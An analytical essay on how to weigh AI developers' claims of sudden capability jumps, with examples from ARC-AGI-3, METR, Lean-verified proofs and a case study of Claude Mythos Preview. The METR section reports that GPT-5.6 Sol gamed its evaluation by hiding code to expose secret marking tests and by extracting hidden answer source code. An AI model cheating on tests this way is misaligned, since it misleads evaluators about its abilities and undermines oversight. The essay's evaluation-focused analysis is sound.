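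Finally, the claim may lie outside the range of the developer's past successes. Bovens and Hartmann discuss how archaeologists might check an unreliable technique for dating artefacts. They can try it on artefacts with dates carved into them, but these must be roughly similar to the artefact in question. A technique that works on objects a thousand years old could still fail badly on much older ones. Likewise, a developer may have been right about several two-month gains because ordinary testing can detect them, but have no experience measuring a model that nearly saturates all of the developer's tests.

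A source's general reliability can hide this problem. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann) defines reliability on a particular report as 1 minus the false-positive rate divided by the true-positive rate. A source that never makes a false report scores 1, even if it misses many real cases. The careless developer in the first example scores 0.78, yet if we knew that a developer was careless, its announcement would raise the probability of a jump with a 2% prior to only about 8%.

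### Announcements as advertising

Many sceptics think the motive to exaggerate is so strong that we should read a developer's announcement, including the technical documents, as advertising. Developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, and announcing it may attract billions more from customers and investors. These sceptics object when commentators repeat the claims as if they came from a neutral source, though they don't conclude that every claim is false.

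Even a refusal to sell the model can fit this view. A company whose model isn't ready, or costs too much to run, loses little by withholding it and may get good publicity. Some critics suspected Anthropic of this when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview before a planned stock market listing, and they also disputed the reporting of its test results.

Defenders reply that few companies attract business customers by warning that their product might be extremely dangerous. Developers also publish long documents admitting mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find, such as accidentally training a model on the private reasoning they meant to use to monitor it. These admissions, and the large differences between companies in what they disclose, would be hard to explain if everything a company published served its short-term sales.

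Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. An admission is good evidence of honesty to the extent that a dishonest company would be unlikely to make it. By that standard, "We made an error in training" is fairly good evidence, while "Our model is too powerful to release" is much weaker because it is also a boast.

Suppose, in the careful-or-careless example, that a careful developer would publish a certain embarrassing admission 50% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time, whether or not the jump is real. Including the admission in the announcement then raises trust in the developer from 49% to 83% and belief in the jump from 43% to 67%. The outside test restored trust to almost the same level but raised belief in the jump to 88%, because the test also provides evidence about the model, while the admission provides evidence only about the developer.

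The argument about advertising can also distract from honest error. Employees who sincerely believe their model is a breakthrough may still be wrong, as Anthropic found when it investigated its staff's claims about Mythos Preview. McGrew likewise uses "liar" as shorthand for various ways Henry could be an unreliable source. Showing that a developer isn't lying removes one cause of false alarms, but their rate could still be high.

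Advertising can be accurate. A carmaker wants to sell cars, but its published fuel consumption may be close to the truth if regulators check it and punish false figures. The same motive produces more exaggeration when the claim is vague or nobody can test it. So it is more useful to ask which parts of an announcement the developer could get away with exaggerating than to decide whether the whole document is advertising.

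### OpenAI and GPT-2

Withholding a model has a precedent. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others or automate abuse. The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Many headlines reduced this to an AI "too dangerous to release".

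OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who distrust later warnings often cite GPT-2 as proof that developers raise false alarms.

But OpenAI had made separate claims about what GPT-2 could do and what people might do with it. Once OpenAI released the full model, anyone could confirm that it wrote much as OpenAI had said. The feared wave of misuse didn't appear in the nine months before that, but OpenAI had described it as a risk, not a prediction, and the delay might have prevented some of it. The episode is a reason to be cautious about developers' warnings of harm, but it gives little reason to think that they invent capabilities for models they withhold.

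The GPT-2 precedent doesn't settle the question of motive either, since sceptics and defenders can both explain the facts. OpenAI was a nonprofit without a commercial product when it announced the model, so it had no sales to lose by waiting. But a month later it created a company that could take investors' money, and the publicity may have helped attract investment.

Withholding a model that is ready and that customers want costs the developer revenue, which makes its stated reasons more credible. But withholding the model also delays the check that would expose an exaggeration. The delay was nine months for GPT-2, and a developer that never releases a model may never face that check.

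### When a weaker version survives

Someone who rejects a developer's claim of a sudden jump can still believe that a smaller gain occurred. The developer's word may be too little evidence to believe that a model is a year ahead of trend, yet still make it quite likely that the model is at least two months ahead. The weaker claim is at least as probable as the stronger one, since a model that is a year ahead is also at least two months ahead. It is often much more probable, because the developer may be exaggerating a real but smaller gain.

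In another invented example, 0.5% of new record models are at least twelve months ahead of trend, and 14.5% are between two and twelve months ahead. A developer would announce a twelve-month jump 90% of the time if it had one, 5% of the time if it had a gain of two to twelve months, and 0.5% of the time otherwise.

| True lead over the trend | Releases out of 100,000 | Announced as a twelve-month jump |
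|---|---|---|
| 12 months or more | 500 | 450 |
| 2 to 12 months | 14,500 | 725 |
| Less than 2 months | 85,000 | 425 |

Only 28% of the 1,600 announcements are true as stated, but in 73% of them the model is at least two months ahead, compared with 15% of all releases. Someone who treated such an announcement as false would probably miss a real gain.

This depends on the assumption that a smaller gain makes exaggeration more likely. If the developer would falsely announce a twelve-month jump 2% of the time whether or not it had a smaller gain, the full claim would have an 18% chance of being true and the weaker version only 30%. Evidence that the developer's method is flawed can therefore leave both versions unlikely. For example, a broken test may show a huge gain when there was none.

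When OpenAI's announcements have been checked, milder versions of the claims have tended to be true. The released o3 beat the FrontierMath scores that most rivals had when OpenAI announced o3. GPT-5 had found solutions to the ten Erdős problems by searching the literature, a much weaker claim than that it had done new mathematics. Because almost any failed claim leaves some milder version true, people should decide which weaker version matters to them before the checks come in.

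## What independent checks add

In the example of the careful and careless developers, an outside test raised our confidence that the jump was real from 43% to 88% because we assumed its result was ten times more likely with a real jump than without one. Real tests often provide weaker evidence, even when the tester is competent and honest. The tester may make the same mistakes as the developer, ordinary progress may produce the same result as a jump, or the tester may not have the model the developer described.

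### Shared errors

Suppose a test detects 90% of real jumps and wrongly reports a jump for 5% of models that didn't make one. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises a prior probability of 5% to 49%. If a second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both tests will wrongly report a jump for only 0.25% of models that didn't make one, and two positive results will have a combined likelihood ratio of 324.

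Now suppose the two tests share a flaw. For 4% of models, the questions from both tests have leaked into the training data, so those models pass both whatever their real ability. Each test alone is still wrong 5% of the time, so looking at either one wouldn't reveal the problem.

| Evidence | False passes per 10,000 models without a jump | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the jump is real |
|---|---|---|---|
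| One test | 500 | 18 | 49% |
| Two independent tests | 25 | 324 | 94% |
| Two tests with a shared flaw | about 401 | about 20 | 52% |

The second flawed test adds almost no evidence, and neither would a hundred more, because the leak alone makes 4% of models falsely pass every test. The likelihood ratio therefore can never exceed 25, which corresponds to a probability of 57%.

An outsider who repeats the developer's test with the same questions and harness can catch an invented or mistyped score, but not a leak of the questions into the model's training data, even if the outsider has no stake in the result. A tester who is paid by the developer but writes new questions may provide more independent evidence than a hostile rival who reuses the old ones.

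Even a fully independent test adds little evidence if most ordinary new models pass it too. If 99% of models with a real jump in capability would pass, and so would 90% of other new models, a pass multiplies the odds that the jump is real by only 1.1.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. People can solve all of them, though players get no instructions and have to work out the goal themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for Astra, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

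Astra's 62.7% supports the claim that it is far better at these games than earlier models, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the same harness. Its 99.9% supports the claim that it can solve almost the whole benchmark when it runs with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. But the comparison that spread was between 99.9% and 7.8%, a gain of 92 points, when the gain with the same harness was 55 points. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison.

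OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that similar memory features tripled Sol's score. If those features had also tripled the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, so Astra's lead would have been large with either harness.

The near-perfect score may still be weak evidence about Astra in particular. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The vendor's figure is unverified. If it is right, a score near 100% with a good harness doesn't distinguish Astra from its predecessors, and Astra's lower score is better evidence of a jump.

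Scores also depend on the test settings. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with no reasoning.

ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", much as it had described o3 in 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, Astra's score of 166 was within about a month of the trend. Both can be right, because results on one benchmark can jump while general capability rises steadily. ARC Prize's test is strong evidence of a jump on its own games but fairly weak evidence of a general one. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

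### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

It is at least clear what each of ARC Prize's two figures measures. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three figures for the model's time horizon, none of which it considered robust.

The problem was cheating, by which METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests METR used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

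| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

There is no clearly right way to score attempts in which a model cheated. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes partly measures skill at finding loopholes. When METR excluded them, it had no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

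The lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If time horizons double every four months, the highest figure represents about 18 months more progress than the lowest. The same test results are therefore consistent with either no jump or an enormous one.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its conclusion therefore adds no further evidence for someone who has already used the trend to set a prior and taken those scores into account. It does look correct, since Epoch's score of 162 for Sol is almost exactly what the trend predicted for June.

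### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, often couldn't be sure which model had answered. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with classifiers that screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when a classifier flagged a test question in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal, which they could score as a failure or send to Opus 4.8.

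The way an evaluator counts refusals can greatly change a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The first score is a fair guide to the performance customers will get if they accept the substitute model. The second mainly reflects how cautious the classifiers were, because Fable 5 never received the blocked questions and might have answered them correctly.

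Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the drop in scores was concentrated in the screened subjects. These include some where governments would most want to confirm a claimed jump in capability.

Agents' Last Exam tried to separate the two models. About 35% of its tasks triggered the safeguards. On tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This comparison is cleaner, but it covers only the tasks that the classifiers let through, so it can't show how good Fable 5 is at the rest.

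ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not expose its private questions on those terms. An evaluator in this position has to choose between testing one model now and protecting the test for later models, since leaked questions are a flaw that several tests can share.

Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so independent testers could not evaluate it. A poor score for Fable 5 would not have refuted a claim about Mythos 5, and a good score would have supported the claim only in the subjects that Anthropic left unrestricted.

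### Evidence that a developer can hand over

All of these tests require access to a model, but if a developer publishes a mathematical proof, others can check it without the model. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, so the check doesn't depend on the author's care or motives.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says an internal system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows this kind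 of solution, though OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The proof came from a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time, 88 hours after the project's first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version of the proof in Lean.

The Lean check has given mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine. It matters little that OpenAI's own model wrote the code, because Lean rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. A person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

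The code may also prove the right theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. For example, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives (roughly, four extra degrees of smoothness), while the closest result in the code needs five and is therefore weaker. When the researchers asked Astra to translate a short false proof of a true statement into Lean, it returned a correct proof instead. They claim only that the Lean code can't show that OpenAI's paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, while OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

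Outsiders have confirmed much less of OpenAI's next release. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from the same internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the problems.

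At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. A group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. It is reasonable to believe the model has solved many open problems, but not to treat all 372 results as established.

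The most thoroughly checked of the autumn's results came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at a rival company, Anthropic. On 20 November, he published a Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Specialists certified the statement and the proof a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had compared its theorem with the standard statement, and several checking programs written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

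A bug in one checker could let a false step through, but separately written checkers are unlikely to have the same bug. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped write the proof, according to his log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That link would be worrying if his were the only check, but it hardly matters when so many others used different software.

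### What a proof leaves open about the model

OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof as evidence of a jump in capability. It described the internal model as significantly more capable than Astra and the model's benchmark performance as unprecedented. The proof shows that OpenAI's system could solve this problem with a great deal of computation and some human direction, but not how much of the success came from a better model.

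The agents in all the groups working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). OpenAI's staff also moved agents from other problems to this one after an early success on a related question, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. To separate the model's contribution from that of this effort, someone would have to give Astra the same problem, help and budget. If Astra would have succeeded half the time and the new model always, the proof has a likelihood ratio of only 2 as evidence that the new model is better, even if the theorem is certainly correct.

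Information from other people may have contributed too. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Infobae reports that the two later accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI says nobody on the project saw their work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Lean can't settle disputes about where ideas came from, because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

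The 722 manuscripts contain only the results OpenAI considered significant after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the model's success rate is about 9%. That is still remarkable for open research problems, but a list of successes alone gives a very different impression. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well, which would also let outsiders see whether the next model solves 10% of the same problems or 40%.

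*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that most results came from one prompt to one agent. This claim about how the model works is much more informative about general ability than any single theorem, but outsiders have to take it on trust because OpenAI has released neither the model nor the prompts.

A correct proof may also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result by Astra combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Because mathematics is so well suited to AI training, a sudden gain in mathematics is only limited evidence of a similar gain in areas such as running a business or designing experiments.

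### Who grants access and who pays

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them. OpenAI gave METR access to the final Sol model, a version without some safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

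Such a veto does the most harm when a developer invites several testers. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of a favourable result if a jump is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. With only one tester, a favourable report is three times as likely if the jump is real, even if the developer would have blocked an unfavourable one. With five independent testers, however, there is an 83% chance of at least one favourable result without any jump. If the developer lets only one favourable report appear and nobody knows about the other tests, such a report is only 1.2 times as likely if the jump is real. Announcing every test in advance would solve this, because readers would notice the missing reports.

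Money can create similar problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so it could prepare for those questions even if Epoch AI ran every test impartially. Comparing a model's scores on the problems OpenAI holds with its scores on the rest would help reveal such preparation. The twelve Astra runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $360,000 in total, and an evaluator that can't afford that will depend on free access or outside funding.

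Developers promised more outside scrutiny in September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company, and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Neither commitment clearly extends to capability claims. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, not whether a model is six months ahead of trend. Embedded evaluators could check capability claims well, since they might see unreleased models and failed runs, but only if they can publish what they find, and METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic's internal data.

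## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access to only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. For weeks, few of the people arguing about the model could use it. By mid-June, enough results were public to judge the main parts of the announcement separately.

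### What Anthropic claimed

On general capability, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. It was comparing the model with Claude Opus 4.6, its own previous best, which affected how large the leap looked. On the 2026 USAMO, an American mathematics competition for school students, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real software problems, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the other models, with 77.8% against 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6.

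The claim about cybersecurity was bolder. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access programme, describes "a leap in these cyber skills" and says AI can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

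Vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in a program) is a different skill from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). A model could be far ahead of the trend in one and ordinary in the other, so we need to judge them separately.

### Anthropic's measure of its own progress

Anthropic supported the general claim with the AECI, its internal version of Epoch's index. The AECI combined scores from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, most internal. To plot its own progress, Anthropic took the best setting of each Claude model and dropped any model that hadn't beaten its predecessors. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one line to the models before it and another to those after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that the rate of progress had doubled.

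Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. A range this wide isn't surprising when the last model is far above the old line. Suppose an index rises one point a month, and a new model scores five points more than the trend predicts. The model is then five months ahead of trend, wherever the breakpoint is. If the breakpoint is six months before the new model and the later line ends at the model's score, that line rises 11 points in six months, for a ratio of 1.8. If the breakpoint is only two months before, the line rises 7 points in two months, for a ratio of 3.5.

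The ratios also depend on very few models. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two months earlier, so a line that starts with that model has only two points. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

Anthropic acknowledged these problems. It recalculated the scores 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the resulting error bars for Mythos Preview as "quite large". Its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. The error bars don't fully reflect this uncertainty, because every random sample came from the same collection. Anthropic also said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

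Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by human researchers, after interviewing the people involved, but admitted that it could not publish the details. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz offers the simpler explanation that Mythos Preview is larger than Opus and Anthropic had learned to use the extra size well. If so, the gain could be a level shift, meaning a one-time jump.

### The first outside tests

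The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results within a week, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level security challenges, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

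Mythos Preview's first-ever completion was less of a sudden breakthrough than it sounds, because Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. The averages are more informative, with Mythos Preview completing 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completing 16. That is a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than going from never finishing to finishing. AISI's simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test couldn't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

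Later in April, AISI tested OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 and found a similar level of ability, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, a difference too small to separate the models. This tie doesn't show that either new model was on trend, because both could have been ahead of it, but many people concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

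METR's test was even less conclusive. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of the model in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 should reach about 17 hours, so 16 hours would be almost exactly on trend. But METR considered this result to be at the upper end of what its tasks could measure, so the true horizon could have been much longer. The statistical method is another source of doubt, since most reasonable alternatives would lower recent estimates of the 50% horizon, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

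*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published in the newsletter Point Estimate in the first days of May, gave the most detailed early estimate of the model's lead. For each cybersecurity benchmark with enough data, it fitted a trend to earlier record scores and calculated how far ahead of that trend Mythos Preview was. The combined estimate was 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. Even the 90th percentile for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months.

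For general capability, the analysis estimated a score on Epoch's index in three ways:

| Method | Estimated ECI score | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's benchmarks, using published scores | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, plus a few other benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Direct conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

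The three estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They are still good evidence against a general lead of six months or more.

Even the small general lead may partly reflect the choice of date. The analysis dated Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their general release, which often comes weeks after selected companies get access. Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model of this class, came out in June and was within half a point of the trend, so ordinary customers never saw a jump on Epoch's index.

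### A stronger version and harder tests

In May, AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 had now finished it in three. The newer version was also the first model to finish the industrial simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.

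AISI also measures a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, using an 80% success rate. In February, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but AISI couldn't measure precisely how far. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one.

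Harder tests of exploit development appeared in the same month. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two new benchmarks led by university researchers. On the first, Mythos Preview reached the highest level for 21 of 41 known flaws, while no other model reached it for any of them with the same harness. On the second, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 known flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15.

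Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran Mythos Preview on both benchmarks itself. The academics who built the first benchmark checked the results and the records of each attempt, which makes a false report much less likely. Their check doesn't remove every advantage a developer might gain by running its own model.

On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. On this version, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

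### Why the estimates went from under one month to seven

The May and June analyses disagree mainly because they used different evidence. The AISI tests available in early May used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. People who said the two companies' models were tied described the tests they had seen accurately, but they wrongly assumed that those tests covered the model Anthropic had announced.

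Several of the older tests were also nearly saturated. *How good is Mythos?* took its strongest evidence against a big jump from CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, because unclear instructions and vague descriptions keep even an excellent model from getting a perfect score. The two benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues described left much more room for higher scores, and did not exist when Anthropic announced the model.

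Epoch's estimate is therefore better evidence about the April model, though seven months could be too high. Much of the lead comes from four sets of tests, and Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on three of them. Also, few older models have scores on the newest benchmarks, which can exaggerate a leading model's gain, as Ho and colleagues warned about the general index. AISI ran the fourth set, its own simulations, and these also showed a large gain for the newer version.

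### Finding flaws

The evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead at finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for this skill, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations published. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June.

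These counts reflect both the model's skill and how much effort went into searching. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. If organisations search three times as much code with an equally good tool, they might find up to three times as many flaws. The programmer Drew Breunig noticed that results in AISI's simulations also depended on spending, since models did better the more computation they used. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discusses Breunig's point that defenders may need to outspend attackers. A fair test of the model's skill at finding flaws would give an older model the same budget on the same code.

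Earlier models also had some ability in security work. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could find them, but doesn't refute it, because recognising a known flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a more demanding test because its code is among the most heavily checked in the world and other AI tools had already searched it. Of the five problems Mythos Preview reported, one was a real but minor flaw and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Those tools had already led to many fixes, so even an outstanding model might have found little, but the result is still some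 evidence against a large jump in capability.

Partners did report other advantages. Cloudflare, an internet security company, found that the model raised few false alarms overall, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. Epoch concludes that the improvement in finding flaws was probably mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. That could save human experts a lot of time even if the model noticed few flaws that its predecessors would have missed.

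### The Firefox test

One of the most widely repeated figures came from a test in which Anthropic gave several models known flaws in an old version of Firefox and asked them to build working exploits. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of 250 attempts. Opus 4.6 had previously succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at a similar task.

Critics pointed out that almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the full success rate fell to 4.4%. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences. So the 72% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could exploit 72% of Firefox's flaws or break into 72% of the browsers people were using.

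The comparison between models still shows a real gain, because the earlier models had the same two flaws available and hardly ever exploited them. Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws in the tests, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. The fall to 4.4% is strong evidence that the headline figure exaggerated the breadth of the skill, but only weak evidence against an improvement.

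### The SWE-bench dispute

The biggest jump on a general benchmark is also among the most doubtful. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, which *How good is Mythos?* puts ten months ahead of trend. In February, OpenAI had checked 138 of these problems and judged that 59.4% of them, about 82, had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved every other problem but none of those 82 would score 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of them to reach 93.9%.

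Mythos Preview could have passed some of the problems by luck, but memorisation is a more worrying explanation. The problems come from public software projects, so the answers may have been in its training data. Anthropic admitted finding signs of memorisation, including one answer that reproduced parts of the official solution exactly. To test how much this mattered, it had an AI model estimate the probability that each answer was memorised, then removed the problems with the highest estimates. With Anthropic's main setting, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points on each of the three versions of SWE-bench tested. Anthropic concluded that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the gain.

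K. Matthew Dupree, a critic of this method, wrote a program showing that if the AI judge sometimes misses memorised answers, a model can still appear to have made a real gain when the whole gain came from memory. SWE-bench Pro uses code that is less likely to appear in training data, yet the judge gave its answers a median 42% chance of being memorised, against 35% for SWE-bench Verified. Either the newer benchmark had leaked more than expected, or the judge was unreliable.

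A better check is to change the questions. Anthropic rewrote 100 questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, so that the right answers were different. Mythos Preview scored higher on the new questions than on the originals, which is good evidence that its CharXiv score didn't come from memorized answers. SWE-bench had no similar check.

The dispute matters less for general capability than it might seem. Removing SWE-bench Pro from the newsletter's estimate lowers the score by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress. That would reduce a two-month lead to a little over one month.

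### Naam's and Marcus's objections

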